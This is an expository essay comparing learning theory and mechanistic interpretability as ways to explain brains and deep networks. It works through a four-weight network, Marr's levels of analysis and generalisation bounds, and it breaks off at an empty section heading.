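# Whether one method can explain minds and deep networks: learning theory, formal analysis and reverse engineering

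## Minds, trained networks and the two ways of studying them

A deep network is a computer program made of many layers of simple units, each of which does a small calculation and passes the result on. Numbers called weights determine what the units calculate. People write the program, but a procedure called training sets the weights, adjusting them a little at a time until the network does well on a collection of examples. The trained network can recognise faces or hold a conversation, and the people who trained it usually cannot say how. Psychologists and neuroscientists have long had a similar problem with human and animal minds.

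Researchers try to explain minds and deep networks in two ways. Formal analysis explains a system by proof or calculation from stated assumptions. One branch of it is learning theory, the mathematical study of what a system can learn, from how much data and computation, and with what guarantees. Reverse engineering uses experiments on the finished system to find out which internal parts produce its behaviour. For deep networks, this field is called mechanistic interpretability. Some researchers hope that a mathematical theory of learning will explain both minds and deep networks. Others expect understanding to come from taking trained systems apart, and still others think each method can be used to answer questions that the other cannot.

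### A network with four weights

Boston University's *Neural Networks I*, a set of lecture notes, contains about the smallest example that has all the parts. The network takes one number x, passes it through one hidden unit (a unit between input and output) and produces one number ŷ, its prediction:

z = w₁x + b₁

h = z if z is positive, otherwise 0

ŷ = w₂h + b₂

Textbooks usually reserve "weights" for w₁ and w₂ and call b₁ and b₂ "biases", but training adjusts all four in the same way, so "weights" can refer to them all. The rule in the middle line, called ReLU, puts a bend in the network's response. Without some kind of bend, a network with any number of layers would reduce to a single linear formula.

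Suppose the training data consist of one example, in which x is 1 and the right answer y is 0. The weights start at w₁ = 1, b₁ = 0.5, w₂ = −2 and b₂ = 1. Then z and h are both 1.5, and the prediction is −2. The loss measures error on the examples. Here it is half the squared difference between prediction and answer, which is ½(−2 − 0)² = 2. Training is a search for weights that make the loss small.

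Gradient descent is the usual way to search. For each weight one works out how fast the loss would rise if that weight alone went up slightly; together these rates form the gradient. An algorithm called backpropagation obtains them by applying the chain rule of calculus backwards from the loss. For w₁ the chain has four links:

∂L/∂w₁ = (ŷ − y) · w₂ · 1 · x = (−2)(−2)(1)(1) = 4

The third number, 1, is the slope of the ReLU when its input is positive. Raising w₁ by 0.01 increases the loss from 2 to 2.0402, close to the 2.04 predicted from the gradient. The other rates are 4 for b₁, −3 for w₂ and −2 for b₂.

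Each weight now changes in the direction opposite to the sign of its rate, by an amount the learning rate controls. With a learning rate of 0.05, w₁ falls to 0.8 and b₁ to 0.3, while w₂ rises to −1.85 and b₂ to 1.1. The new prediction is −0.935 and the new loss is 0.437. Training a large network means repeating this step many times, for millions of weights or more, usually with a small random batch of examples at each step.

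### Doing well on new examples

People train networks to generalise, which means performing well on examples that training did not use. A low loss on the training examples is only a means to that, and the single example here barely constrains what the network does on other inputs. Setting w₂ = 0 and b₂ = 0 gives a loss of exactly zero at x = 1, and so does setting w₁ = 1, b₁ = 0, w₂ = −1 and b₂ = 1. At x = 2 the first network outputs 0 and the second outputs −1, and nothing in the training data favours either.

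Higham and Higham (2018), in *Deep Learning*, a tutorial for mathematicians, use the example of ten points on a map that represent oil-drilling sites, some successful and some not. Their network takes the two coordinates of a site as inputs, followed by a layer of two units, a layer of three and two outputs, with 23 parameters in all. The target output is (1, 0) for a successful site and (0, 1) for a failure, and the loss is half the squared distance between output and target, averaged over the ten sites. Training divides the whole map into two regions, so the network predicts success or failure at any proposed site, but the accuracy of those predictions depends on ground that nobody has drilled.

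The standard remedy is to hold back some of the data and test the network on it. *Deep Learning with Python* uses this procedure in an experiment on MNIST, a collection of small, labelled images of handwritten digits. The labels are shuffled so that they bear no relation to the images, and a modest network with a single hidden layer is trained on the result. Its loss still falls on the training images but never improves on the held-out ones, because the network has memorised its examples and learned nothing that applies to new images. A network of the same design does generalise when the labels are correct, so its architecture and learning rule cannot explain this unless the structure of the data is also taken into account.

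### What each method starts from

Formal analysis tries to derive what training will do from the ingredients that go into it. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) lists four: the architecture, the data, the task (an objective that measures performance on the data) and the learning rule, together with its starting weights and settings such as the learning rate. In the four-weight network, the ingredients are the three equations, the pair x = 1 and y = 0, the half squared error, and updates with a learning rate of 0.05 from the given starting weights.

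An example from the Boston University notes gives the flavour. Take a loss that depends on a single weight, L(w) = 3w² − 4w + 5, which is lowest at w = 2/3. Its slope is 6w − 4, which equals 6(w − 2/3). One step of gradient descent with learning rate η therefore gives

w_new − 2/3 = (1 − 6η)(w − 2/3)

Every step multiplies the distance to the minimum by the same factor. If η is below 1/3, the factor lies between −1 and 1 and the weight converges to the minimum. If η is above 1/3, every step overshoots by more than the distance it began with, and the loss grows. The algebra covers every starting point and learning rate without running any training. It works because this loss is a parabola, unlike the loss of a deep network. Much of the work in formal analysis is finding assumptions simple enough to calculate with but close enough to real training to be of interest.

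Reverse engineering starts from the finished weights and the activations, which are the numbers the units produce when the network runs. Suppose someone receives the four-weight network after its one step of training and knows nothing of its history. The hidden unit is active when 0.8x + 0.3 is above zero, which means x is above −0.375. The output is 1.1 below that point and falls by 1.48 (1.85 times 0.8) for each increase of 1 in x above it. If this reading is right, holding the hidden unit at zero while x is 1 should raise the output from −0.935 to 1.1, and it does. This account fully describes what the network computes, but it doesn't show why training arrived at these weights or what another run from a different start would have produced.

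Nobody can work out what a network of realistic size does by reading its weights in this way. Researchers instead look for intermediate structures called features and circuits. Features are what a network represents internally, often as directions in the space of its activations. Circuits are sets of connected parts that together carry out an identifiable computation. This work, now called mechanistic interpretability, began before it had that name. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), traces it back to 1986, when Geoffrey Hinton showed that networks can learn to spread concepts over many units. In 2014 Zeiler and Fergus examined AlexNet, an influential image classifier, and found that its early layers detected edges while deeper layers responded to increasingly complex patterns. Formal work on networks is older still, and in 1969 Minsky and Papert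 were already working out which functions particular architectures could represent.

### Complexity without secrecy

Simon and colleagues point out that the equations governing a deep network's training are explicit from the start, and that an experimenter can record every weight, activation, gradient and loss value along the way. In that sense, deep networks are not the black boxes people often call them. Physicists and biologists, by contrast, mostly have to infer the laws of their systems from observation. Networks are still hard to understand, Simon and colleagues argue, because their ingredients interact in nonlinear, coupled and high-dimensional ways, and because natural data have so far resisted simple description.

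The four-weight network already shows some of this. The rate for w₁ contains w₂ as a factor, so how far one weight moves depends on the current value of another. If the input changes from 1 to −1, the hidden unit's output drops to zero, the rates for w₁, b₁ and w₂ become zero, and the example changes only b₂. A patient reader can work through all of this on paper for four weights. For a network with 23, Higham and Higham warn that exhaustive search is infeasible and that no one can guarantee finding the lowest loss. For some positions of the sites and some starting weights, their software did not reach an acceptable solution.

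Designers are in no better position than anyone else because, as Barez and colleagues put it, they specify how models learn but not what they learn. Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, quotes his co-founder Chris Olah as saying that such systems are "grown more than they are built". The description of how a network learns is also far shorter than the description of the trained network. In *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, Lillicrap and Kording (2019) compare the fewer than 100 lines of code needed to define a network that can learn to recognise objects with the millions of weights that characterise it after training.

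### How a brain differs

Much about the brain is still unknown, including its learning rule. Learning changes the strength of synapses, the connections between neurons, but neuroscientists do not know how a brain determines which synapses to strengthen or weaken so that behaviour improves. They call this the credit assignment problem. *Vectorized instructive signals in cortical dendrites during a brain-computer interface task* notes that backpropagation solves it for artificial networks. The brain may use a relative of backpropagation, though the long-standing objection is that the algorithm is biologically implausible. *‘Backpropagation and the brain’ realized in cortical error neuron microcircuits* defends the hypothesis by pointing to neurons, found in species from birds to humans, that appear to encode errors.

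Knowledge of the wiring is also patchy. A complete map of an animal's neurons and synapses is called a connectome. According to *Distributed control circuits across a brain-and-cord connectome*, until recently only worms, sea squirts and comb jellies had been mapped completely, with between a thousand and ten thousand synapses each. The fruit fly has about a hundred million. *Sexual dimorphism in the complete connectome* describes mapping the central nervous system of one male fly. The team imaged its 0.082 cubic millimetres of tissue with seven electron microscopes over 13 months. People then spent an estimated 44 person-years correcting the computer's tracing, and ended with 166,691 neurons. The software that located the synapses had an average precision of 0.82 and a recall of 0.81, so nearly a fifth of the synapses it marked were spurious and it missed nearly a fifth of the real ones.

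Mapping a human brain would be far harder than mapping a fly's. *A multi-resolution imaging and analysis pipeline for comparative circuit reconstruction in insects* puts the current ceiling for imaging at this resolution at about one cubic millimetre, and a human brain occupies more than a million. A map of the contacts between neurons also would not be equivalent to a file of weights. Backpropagation requires the strength of every connection and the exact function by which every unit turns input into output. Neuroscientists have neither for a brain, whereas engineers have both for an artificial network, as *Technical development of two-photon optogenetic stimulation* observes.

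Both methods therefore work differently when applied to minds. A theorist has to guess at the learning rule, which an engineer could look up for a trained network, and an experimenter has to work from samples of the activity and fragments of the circuit. Many researchers who study the mind start instead with the problem it has to solve, which is one of the three levels of analysis that the vision scientist David Marr distinguished.

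### The main positions

Vanessa Kosoy makes the strongest claim for theory. In *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023), she says people need a general mathematical theory of intelligent agents to build advanced AI that reliably acts on human values. In her view, experimental data are insufficient without such a theory, but the two together can be powerful.

Lillicrap and Kording think people can understand the rules by which a network learns, but perhaps not what it has learned. They conjecture that the same is true of brains.

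Simon and colleagues aim for a physics-like theory of training, "learning mechanics", that predicts aggregate quantities without tracking every weight. They see it as complementary to mechanistic interpretability, much as physics is to biology.

The most ambitious researchers in mechanistic interpretability, who reverse engineer networks, want to understand them fully. The essay *an ambitious vision for interpretability* states that goal and proposes to work towards it through simpler circuits and stricter tests of whether they account for a network's behaviour. A more pragmatic camp in the field has given up on complete understanding and looks for partial knowledge that helps with a particular task.

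## What an explanation can be asked to do

People who disagree about how to explain a deep network are often answering different questions. An engineer may want to know which units detect fur, which can't be learned from a proof that a certain kind of network will do well on new photographs. A theorist may want to know how many photographs the next network will need, and a diagram of the fur detector won't help with that. So explaining a learning system starts with saying what one wants to know about it.

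### Five questions

The table separates five questions and shows what a good answer to each must provide. The last column uses the network with four weights, after its single step of training in every row except the training row.

| | Question | What a good answer delivers | In the four-weight network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generalisation | Why can the system do well on new examples at all? | A guarantee: a limit on the error, with the assumptions under which it holds | None is available, since one example leaves almost everything open |
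| Training | How will training proceed? | A quantitative prediction, made before the run | One step will cut the loss from 2 to 0.437 |
| Algorithm | What algorithm does the finished system run? | A successful intervention: changing a part has the effect that the account predicts | Holding the hidden unit at zero when x = 1 raises the output from −0.935 to 1.1 |
| New inputs | What will the system do on a new kind of input? | An extrapolation that holds outside the range already examined | At x = 10 the output will be −14.255 |
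| Purpose | Why does it behave as it does, given the problem it was shaped to solve? | Predictions of behaviour, mistakes included, from the problem alone | Training pushes the output towards 0 at x = 1, and no example constrains it elsewhere |

A guarantee differs from a prediction in that it covers the worst case its assumptions allow. Theorists often state it as a generalisation bound, a proved upper limit on the gap between error in training and error on new data. If a theorem shows that a classifier will be wrong about at most 40% of new images, and it is wrong about 2%, the guarantee was correct but would have been a poor forecast. Simon and colleagues prioritise accurate predictions of the average case over rigorous bounds on the worst case. A guarantee also has to assume something about the data because, by the no-free-lunch theorem of 1996, no single learning strategy generalises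 on completely arbitrary data.

In the four-weight network, answering the algorithm question also tells us what the network does on new inputs, because one short formula covers every x. Large networks have no such formula. Researchers may learn what a circuit does on the sentences they tried without knowing whether other parts take over on other kinds of sentences. *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (Nguyen, 2026) observes that the regularities people have found in deep learning typically apply only within closely related settings. The law of gravity, by contrast, covers both a falling stone and the Moon's orbit.

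The purpose question has produced testable predictions. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) describes an example from McCoy and colleagues. Developers train language models mainly to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a text. McCoy and colleagues reasoned that such a model should do better when the right answer is a common piece of text, even on tasks where frequency ought not to matter. They tested GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, on counting the letters in a list. It was right 97% of the time when the answer was 30 and 17% of the time when the answer was 29, presumably because people write "30" more often. When it decoded messages in a simple cipher, its accuracy was 51% for likely sentences and 13% for unlikely strings of words. McCoy and colleagues could predict this pattern without looking inside the model, but the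 pattern does not explain how GPT-4 counts.

### Marr's cash register

The best-known scheme for separating such questions comes from the study of vision. Marr (1982) argued that we have to understand any information-processing machine at three levels, which he explained using a supermarket cash register.

The top level, the computational theory, covers what the machine does and why. A cash register adds. To explain why it adds and does not, say, multiply, Marr started from what shoppers would think fair:

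- Buying nothing costs nothing, and adding nothing to a purchase leaves its price unchanged.
- The order in which the goods reach the cashier does not affect the total.
- Splitting the goods into two piles and paying for each separately does not affect it either.
- Buying an item and returning it for a refund costs nothing overall.

These conditions do not quite define addition, though Marr calls it a theorem that they do. Other operations satisfy them too, including addition on a clock face, where 9 + 4 = 1. Excluding clock addition requires a further condition, such as that buying more never costs less. The example still shows that a computational theory needs constraints that are true of the situation and tight enough to pick out one operation.

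The middle level covers how the machine represents numbers and the algorithm it uses to work on them. Thirty-seven is 37 in Arabic numerals, 100101 in binary and XXXVII in Roman numerals. Arabic numerals make it easy to see whether a number is a power of 10 and hard to see whether it is a power of 2, and binary does the reverse. With Arabic numerals, the register can add the rightmost digits first and carry. The bottom level is the physical device. A child with a pencil may follow the same algorithm as the register's transistors, and two engineers once built a tic-tac-toe machine out of Tinkertoys, a wooden construction set.

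Marr thought the levels were only loosely connected, so evidence could refute an account at one level without refuting the account at another. For example, he and Tomaso Poggio proposed an algorithm by which the brain might match the left eye's image to the right eye's. Experiments on human perception convinced them that the brain does not use it, so they replaced the algorithm and kept the computational theory. Some phenomena are also explained mainly at one level. Physical mechanism largely explains the afterimage of a light bulb. An explanation of the Necker cube, a line drawing that seems to flip between two orientations, has to mention the two possible cubes.

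Marr thought the top level mattered most. He compared researchers who hope to explain perception from neurons alone to someone who examines feathers to find out how birds fly. *Multilevel Interpretability Of Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) urges people who study deep networks to adopt his scheme, but gives the levels more equal weight, holding that each contributes something the others lack.

### Where learning belongs

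The designer of a cash register chooses its algorithm, whereas a deep network acquires its algorithm through training. Training also has a goal, an algorithm and hardware, so anyone who applies Marr's levels to deep learning has to choose between applying them to the training and applying them to the trained network, and researchers have made different choices.

*Levels of Analysis for Machine Learning* (Hamrick and Mohamed, 2020) applies the levels of goal, algorithm and implementation to training. One example is DQN, which learned to play Atari video games. Its goal is to choose the actions that earn the most reward. Its algorithm is Q-learning, which keeps revising an estimate of the reward each action will lead to. Its implementation includes the design of the network. This describes the learner well, but it has no obvious place for how the trained system tracks a ball.

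*The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024) finds that Marr's levels apply only trivially to a trained network until someone interprets its internals. Without an interpretation, the "representations" are just lists of activations and the "algorithm" is the network's calculation from input to output. Researchers who do interpret the internals assign them to different levels. Ku and colleagues put circuits at the implementation level, alongside circuits of neurons in the brain. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) reserves that level for the matrix multiplications and the chips that run them, which engineers already understand essentially completely, and looks for explanations at the two levels above.

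Poggio, who had worked out the original scheme with Marr in the 1970s, came to think that it had left out learning altogether. In *The Levels of Understanding framework, revised*, Poggio (2012) proposed five levels, from the top down: evolution, learning and development, computation, algorithms, and hardware. He argued that someone who knows how to make a machine learn to recognise objects can reproduce that ability without knowing which algorithm the machine ends up using. Likewise, someone who knew how to evolve learning machines would not need to understand how they learn. This describes deep learning rather well, although Poggio did not have it in mind. In the same report, he called deep networks "likely to be just a distraction", a few months before AlexNet drew wide attention to them.

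Poggio printed two objections from colleagues. Joel Leibo could not see how anyone could completely describe a system at the "level" of learning, and asked whether evolution was just another learning algorithm. Keith Nishihara pointed out that learning has its own computational theory, algorithms and mechanisms, and suggested setting it beside the visual system, with three levels for each. Nishihara's arrangement seems better for deep networks. It applies Marr's scheme twice, so that an account of gradient descent cannot be mistaken for an account of what the trained network does. But Poggio was right that standards of explanation change, and that some researchers now accept a working recipe for learning as a sufficient explanation.

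### Physics, biology and psychology

Simon and colleagues compare learning mechanics to physics, mechanistic interpretability to biology, and the study of a model's capabilities, personality and goals to psychology. In a footnote, they call these three sciences roughly analogous to Marr's levels, with physics matched to physical implementation, biology to the algorithm and psychology to what the system computes.

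The match with Marr's levels is good in the middle and poor at the top and bottom. Mechanistic interpretability looks for algorithms, which belong to Marr's middle level. Learning mechanics does not fit his bottom level, physical implementation, because its equations would hold on any chip that did the arithmetic accurately. Marr's top level is an analysis of the problem, but he linked experiments on behaviour mainly to the middle level, since different algorithms fail in different ways. Ku and colleagues treat the training objective as the starting point for explanations at Marr's top level, whereas Simon and colleagues treat it as part of the physics.

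Another comparison by Simon and colleagues, with evolution, fits better. They hope learning mechanics will explain how the mechanisms studied in interpretability arose, as evolution does for those studied in biology. That puts learning mechanics close to Poggio's level of learning.

### Lillicrap and Kording's argument from compression

The algorithm question may have no answer short enough to use. Lillicrap and Kording argue for this from the premise that people have so far understood only what they can describe compactly. They count the code that trains a network as understood because it is short and because researchers who know it can adapt it to new problems.

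How compact a description can be depends on the task. There are 255,168 possible games of tic-tac-toe, yet a player who follows three rules will never lose. Nobody has found a comparably short set of rules for Go, though people have long written instructional books about it. If a plausible game has 800 moves with about 100 options for each, there are 100⁸⁰⁰, or 10¹⁶⁰⁰, plausible games. A rule that eliminated half of them would still leave about 10¹⁵⁹⁹·⁷. Any short list of rules for Go omits others that make a large difference to how well one plays.

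Trained networks are also hard to compress. Lillicrap and Kording report that researchers could not readily shrink networks trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, below about 100,000 adjustable numbers, which is still too many for a person to make sense of. They argue that this is because most of the information in a capable system comes from the world, which is full of particulars. Adults know, for example, that balloons are made of rubber or foil and that children and clowns often hold them, facts that cannot be derived from any general principle. People recognise roughly 30,000 categories of object and seem to store more than a megabyte of information about their own language. A system with a person's range of abilities should therefore be harder to compress than one that only plays Go.

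Many neuroscientists hope for a mid-level description of the brain, like the physicist's description of a gas by its temperature and pressure, an example Marr had used to argue for levels of explanation. Lillicrap and Kording answer that the atoms of a gas are interchangeable and soon lose any trace of their past, while each brain cell may be unique and may carry traces of the animal's whole life. They conclude that where nobody can describe the environment compactly, no compact mid-level model could perform the task. Researchers can still give the recipe for training (the architecture, the loss and the learning rule) and point to the data, though not summarise it. For brains, the genome limits the recipe to six billion bits, many of them redundant. Lillicrap and Kording therefore advise neuroscientists to ask how the brain learns to work instead of how it works.

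This is a serious difficulty for anyone who wants a short program that could replace the network, but it matters less for more modest aims. Knowing that a dictionary is in alphabetical order is enough to explain how to find any word in it, without repeating the definitions. An account of a network might likewise describe how it stores and retrieves details without listing them. Lillicrap and Kording acknowledge that a model that leaves things out could help to predict eye movements. They also concede that someone may yet find an intermediate language for describing trained networks, and that brains may be more modular than networks and so easier to describe.

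At least one team has tried to give a working description of part of a network. Rabiza, in *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI*, recounts how Cammarata and colleagues at OpenAI studied the neurons that respond to curves in InceptionV1, an image classifier. They traced the connections back to the input, summarised the circuit as simple edge filters that combine into lines and then into curves, and set out to build the same algorithm into a new network from scratch. But curves are among the simplest things in a picture, so Lillicrap and Kording could accept this case and keep their argument. The part was also small. According to Rabiza, the team analysed a family of 10 neurons in a network with 5 to 6 million parameters, while GPT-3, a language model from 2020, has 175 billion.

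Other critics doubt that people understand the recipe. In *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning*, Stein and Raidl (2026) argue that training is itself a complex system, sensitive to the starting weights and the data, in which each update changes the conditions for the next. The four-weight network shows how much the starting weights can matter, even when the code is the same. If b₁ starts at −0.99 and the other weights are as before, the hidden unit receives an input of 0.01, switches on and begins to learn. If b₁ starts at −1.01, the unit receives −0.01 and outputs zero, and its own weights never change, however long training on that one example continues. A researcher can therefore know every line of a training program and still be unable to answer the training question, though Lillicrap and Kording are right that the code is what one would want for building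 a different network.

In *Explanatory models in neuroscience*, Cao and Yamins (2021) offer a way to make a system intelligible without a compact account of its middle level, by tracing how its behaviour depends on the factors responsible for it, including the task, evolution and development. This helps answer the purpose and training questions, but someone who wants to know which part to change to correct an error still needs an answer to the algorithm question.

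### What philosophers ask of a mechanism

Rabiza applies an account of mechanistic explanation from the philosophy of science to deep networks. On this account, a mechanism consists of parts, the things the parts do, and the organisation through which they produce the phenomenon. Researchers discover it by breaking the system down into parts and functions, working out which part performs which function, and sometimes rebuilding the whole as a model.

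By this standard, a model that only reproduces the relation between inputs and outputs explains nothing, however accurate it is. *Large Language Models as Modal Models in Linguistics* (2026) traces the point to the philosopher Carl Craver, who called such models "phenomenal". In 2011 Craver and David Kaplan proposed that a model explains only to the extent that it maps onto the underlying mechanism. Since every usable model leaves something out, Cao and Yamins revised the condition in 2024 to explicitly allow abstraction.

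Ayonrinde and Jaburi apply similar ideas in their definition of mechanistic interpretability. Its explanations must concern the network itself rather than the larger product built around it, refer to things that really exist in the network, follow the causes step by step, and be open to refutation. The definition excludes explanations by general law and by purpose, which are needed to answer the training question and the purpose question. It also requires an explanation to get the intermediate steps right as well as the output, since two programs can sort a list into the same order by different steps. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call this explanatory faithfulness, and researchers have developed tests that check circuits for it.

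Ayonrinde and Jaburi believe that a network that generalises already contains an explanation of its own behaviour, which researchers can extract. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, reject the idea that there is one true way to divide a network into parts. Biologists study ecosystems, organs and molecules without deciding which is the real level, and Williams and colleagues think people who study networks should likewise choose the division that best serves their purpose, such as prediction or intervention. Ayonrinde and Jaburi agree that the best explanation depends on its purpose and the precision needed, so the two papers are closer in practice than they first appear.

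The greatest strength of circuit explanations is that evidence could refute them. According to *Evaluating Explanations* (2025), they do poorly at unification, which means explaining many phenomena with a few principles. For example, a correct account of the curve detectors may not explain how the same network recognises fur.

### Explanations too large for one person

Lillicrap and Kording assume that understanding has to be compact, which raises the question of whether an explanation must be simple enough for a person to hold in mind. Ayonrinde and Jaburi also connect understanding with compression, but note that a zip file compresses data without helping anyone understand it, so an explanation must also use concepts that people can grasp. They worry that networks may rely on "alien concepts", which affect what a network does but could not be translated into terms people understand. Mechanistic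 interpretability depends on what they call explanatory optimism, the hope that such concepts are rare or unimportant, even if people need plenty of time, notes and software to follow an explanation. They offer no argument that this hope is justified and invite others to prove or refute it.

Rabiza is more doubtful about complete explanations. If each part's function depends heavily on many other parts, taking the network apart may explain only small subsystems. He suggests that explanations based on the overall pattern of connections might then do better, because they make use of the system's complexity. Chirimuuta, in *Prediction versus Understanding in Computationally Enhanced Neuroscience*, argues that the models that predict a neural system most accurately give scientists less understanding of it.

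How much an explanation's size matters depends on the question. A computer can check a proof that is too long for anyone to read, and researchers can test whether an intervention has the predicted effect even if no one can follow the whole explanation behind the prediction. Size is a greater obstacle when people have to judge for themselves whether an explanation still applies, for example to an untested kind of input.

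## Proving that a learner will generalise

Learning theory tries to establish when a low error in training is evidence of a low error on new data. It usually assumes that training examples and new cases are drawn independently from the same unknown source. A classifier's true error is the probability that it gets a new case wrong, and its training error is the fraction of the training examples it gets wrong. A generalisation bound limits the gap between the two. The limit holds only with high probability, because the training sample may be unrepresentative. Theorists call a learner that meets such a standard "probably approximately correct", or PAC, and trace the idea to a 1984 paper by Leslie Valiant.

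### Counting the classifiers

Take first a classifier that someone chose before seeing any data. Each example is then like the toss of a biased coin, where the bias is the true error. A standard result called Hoeffding's inequality states that over n examples, the chance that the training error and the true error differ by more than t is at most

2e^(−2nt²)

If a classifier is chosen without using a set of 50,000 examples, there is a 95% chance that its error on them is within 0.6 percentage points of its true error. Testing on held-out data works for the same reason, and 10,000 unused images are enough to estimate the true error to within 1.4 points at the same confidence level.

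The inequality does not apply directly to a trained network, because training chose the network for its score on those very examples. If 1,000 people each guess the results of ten coin tosses, it is more likely than not that someone will get all ten right, and that person's record is no evidence of skill. The remedy is to make sure that none of the classifiers the learner could have chosen has a misleading score. If there are |H| of them, the chance that at least one misleads by more than t is no greater than the sum of the separate chances, which is |H| · 2e^(−2nt²). Setting this equal to a small number δ and solving for t gives a bound that holds with probability at least 1 − δ:

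gap ≤ √( (ln|H| + ln(2/δ)) / 2n )

The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) proves its bounds for finite classes in the same way. Theorists call these uniform convergence bounds because they hold for every classifier in H at once. They apply to whichever classifier training picks, so no analysis of the training is needed.

That generality makes the bound loose for large networks. A network with a million weights of 32 bits each has 2^32,000,000 possible settings, a number whose natural logarithm is about 22 million. With 50,000 examples and δ at 5%, the limit on the gap is 14.9. An error rate cannot exceed 1, so the bound is vacuous, and bringing it down to 0.1 would take more than a billion examples. If the learner could only choose among networks that fit into a 10,000-bit description, the same formula would give 0.26, and a network from that class with no training errors would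 be right on at least 74% of new cases.

### VC dimension and Rademacher complexity

Counting settings is crude, because many settings produce the same classifier and a class with continuous weights has infinitely many. Theorists instead measure how flexibly a class can label data.

The VC dimension, named after Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis, is the size of the largest set of points that the class can label in every possible way. Straight lines in a plane can separate three points at the corners of a triangle in all eight ways, but no four points in all sixteen, so their VC dimension is 3. For a class of dimension d, the gap is at most of the order of √(d log n / n). *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) explains that a class has a uniform guarantee covering every possible source of data if and only if its VC dimension is finite. A class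 with few weights can still have a large VC dimension. Sine curves with a single adjustable frequency have an infinite one, because a fast enough wave can fit any labels on suitably placed points. For standard networks, though, the dimension grows with the number of weights.

Rademacher complexity measures how well a class of classifiers can fit noise. To estimate it, researchers label the training inputs +1 or −1 by tossing a coin, find the classifier in the class that agrees best with those labels, and average the agreement over many rounds of tossing. Agreement is scaled so that 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect fit. A class that scores near 1 can fit almost any labelling of the training inputs, so the resulting bound on its generalisation error is useless.

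### Networks that memorise random labels

In 2016, many theorists hoped that trained networks were simpler than their number of weights suggested. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues tested this in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016) by training standard image classifiers twice, once on the real labels and once on random labels. They left the architecture, learning rate and other settings unchanged. Their main data set was CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 small training photographs in ten classes, so guessing is right 10% of the time. The table gives results without regularisation (techniques that discourage overfitting, such as penalising large weights).

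| Network | Weights | Real labels: test accuracy | Random labels: training accuracy | Random labels: test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception | 1,649,402 | 85.75% | 100% | 9.78% |
| Small AlexNet | 1,387,786 | 76.07% | 99.82% | 9.86% |
| Plain network, three hidden layers | 1,735,178 | 52.39% | 100% | 10.48% |

The networks learned the random labels almost perfectly, and training took only a little longer. They could also fit images of pure noise. On ImageNet, where more than a million images were given random labels from 1,000 categories, a larger Inception network learned 95.20% of the labels. The shuffled-label experiment on handwritten digits described earlier is a small version of this test.

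The experiment rules out every explanation that would apply equally to both runs. On random labels, the gap between training and test error was about 90 percentage points. Any valid bound that depends only on the architecture, the images and the training procedure must allow for a gap that large, so it cannot explain the gap of 14 points on the real labels. This excludes bounds based on the VC dimension or Rademacher complexity of the whole class of networks. It also excludes uniform stability, which measures how little replacing one training example changes the trained network, because it ignores the labels too. Gradient descent cannot be restricted to a small set of simple networks either, since here it reached networks that had memorised random labels.

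Explicit regularisation does not explain why these networks generalise. Adding a weight penalty and random cropping raised the small Inception's test accuracy from 85.75% to 89.05%, but most of the accuracy was there without them. On ImageNet, the network still learned about 90% of the random labels with regularisers on. The one exception was a small AlexNet, which failed to fit random labels under a weight penalty.

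None of this contradicts the theorems. They state what is needed to guarantee generalisation for every source of data, and a learner can do well on a particular source without that guarantee. Zhang and colleagues did not rule out explanations based on the labels or on properties of the particular network that training produced.

### Keeping only the networks that training finds

Theorists took up that option with bounds based on the trained weights, such as how far they had moved from their starting values. Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, first tested how these bounds changed with the amount of training data. They trained five-layer networks on the MNIST digits until the networks classified 99% of the training images correctly by a wide margin. With more training images, the test error fell roughly as 1/n^0.43,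 but the weights also moved further, and the bounds grew at least as fast as n^0.68. So the theory predicted worse performance from more data. The problem was less severe when each training step used a larger batch of examples.

Nagarajan and Kolter then asked whether uniform convergence would work with a better choice of class. They took the smallest useful class, which contains only the classifiers that the algorithm produces from typical samples of the data, all of which have a tiny true error. Even for this class, they constructed cases in which the best possible uniform bound is almost 1.

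Their simplest case is a linear classifier, which scores an input by a weighted sum and reads the class from the sign. A few coordinates of each input carry the true class, and a very large number carry random noise. After one pass of gradient descent, the weights on the signal point in the right direction, and the weights on the noise are a sum of the noise from all the training examples, each with the sign of its class. The scores work out as follows, where a positive number means a correct answer:

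- On a new example, the signal contributes 4 and the noise contributes roughly 0, because fresh noise is nearly unrelated to the old. The answer is right.
- On a training example, the signal contributes 4 and the noise about 32, because the weights contain a copy of that same noise. The answer is right.
- On a training example with its noise reversed, the total is about 4 − 32 = −28. The answer is wrong.

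The classifier therefore fails on every item in a noise-reversed copy of its training set, although it does well on fresh data. Noise and reversed noise are equally probable, so this artificial copy is as typical a sample as the original. A uniform bound can leave out a small fraction of samples, but it must leave out the same ones for every classifier in the class. It must therefore cover a classifier whose true error is near 0 but whose error on some typical sample is 1, which forces the bound up to almost 1.

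The same thing happened in a network with a hidden layer of 100,000 ReLU units, trained to tell apart points on two spheres in 1,000 dimensions, one with radius 1 and the other with radius 1.1. Its test error fell as the number of training examples rose from about 4,000 to 65,000. Nagarajan and Kolter then moved every training point to the other sphere and changed its label to match, and the network misclassified all of them. Its boundary bulged around each training point but ran between the spheres almost everywhere else. They conjecture that deep networks in general learn something that is simple on a large scale but has small irregularities, which hardly affect the error on new data but make uniform bounds useless.

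For ordinary deep networks, this remains a conjecture. The proof concerns bounds on the gap in both directions, and uniform bounds may still work when training includes explicit regularisation. *the other paper that killed deep learning theory* nevertheless calls the result devastating for this line of research, and argues that any successor must stop bounding the worst case over a class. *Maybe I was too harsh on deep learning theory (three days ago)*, a later essay by the same author, softens that judgement because of work on infinitely wide or deep networks rather than a repaired bound.

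### Weighting classifiers instead of counting them

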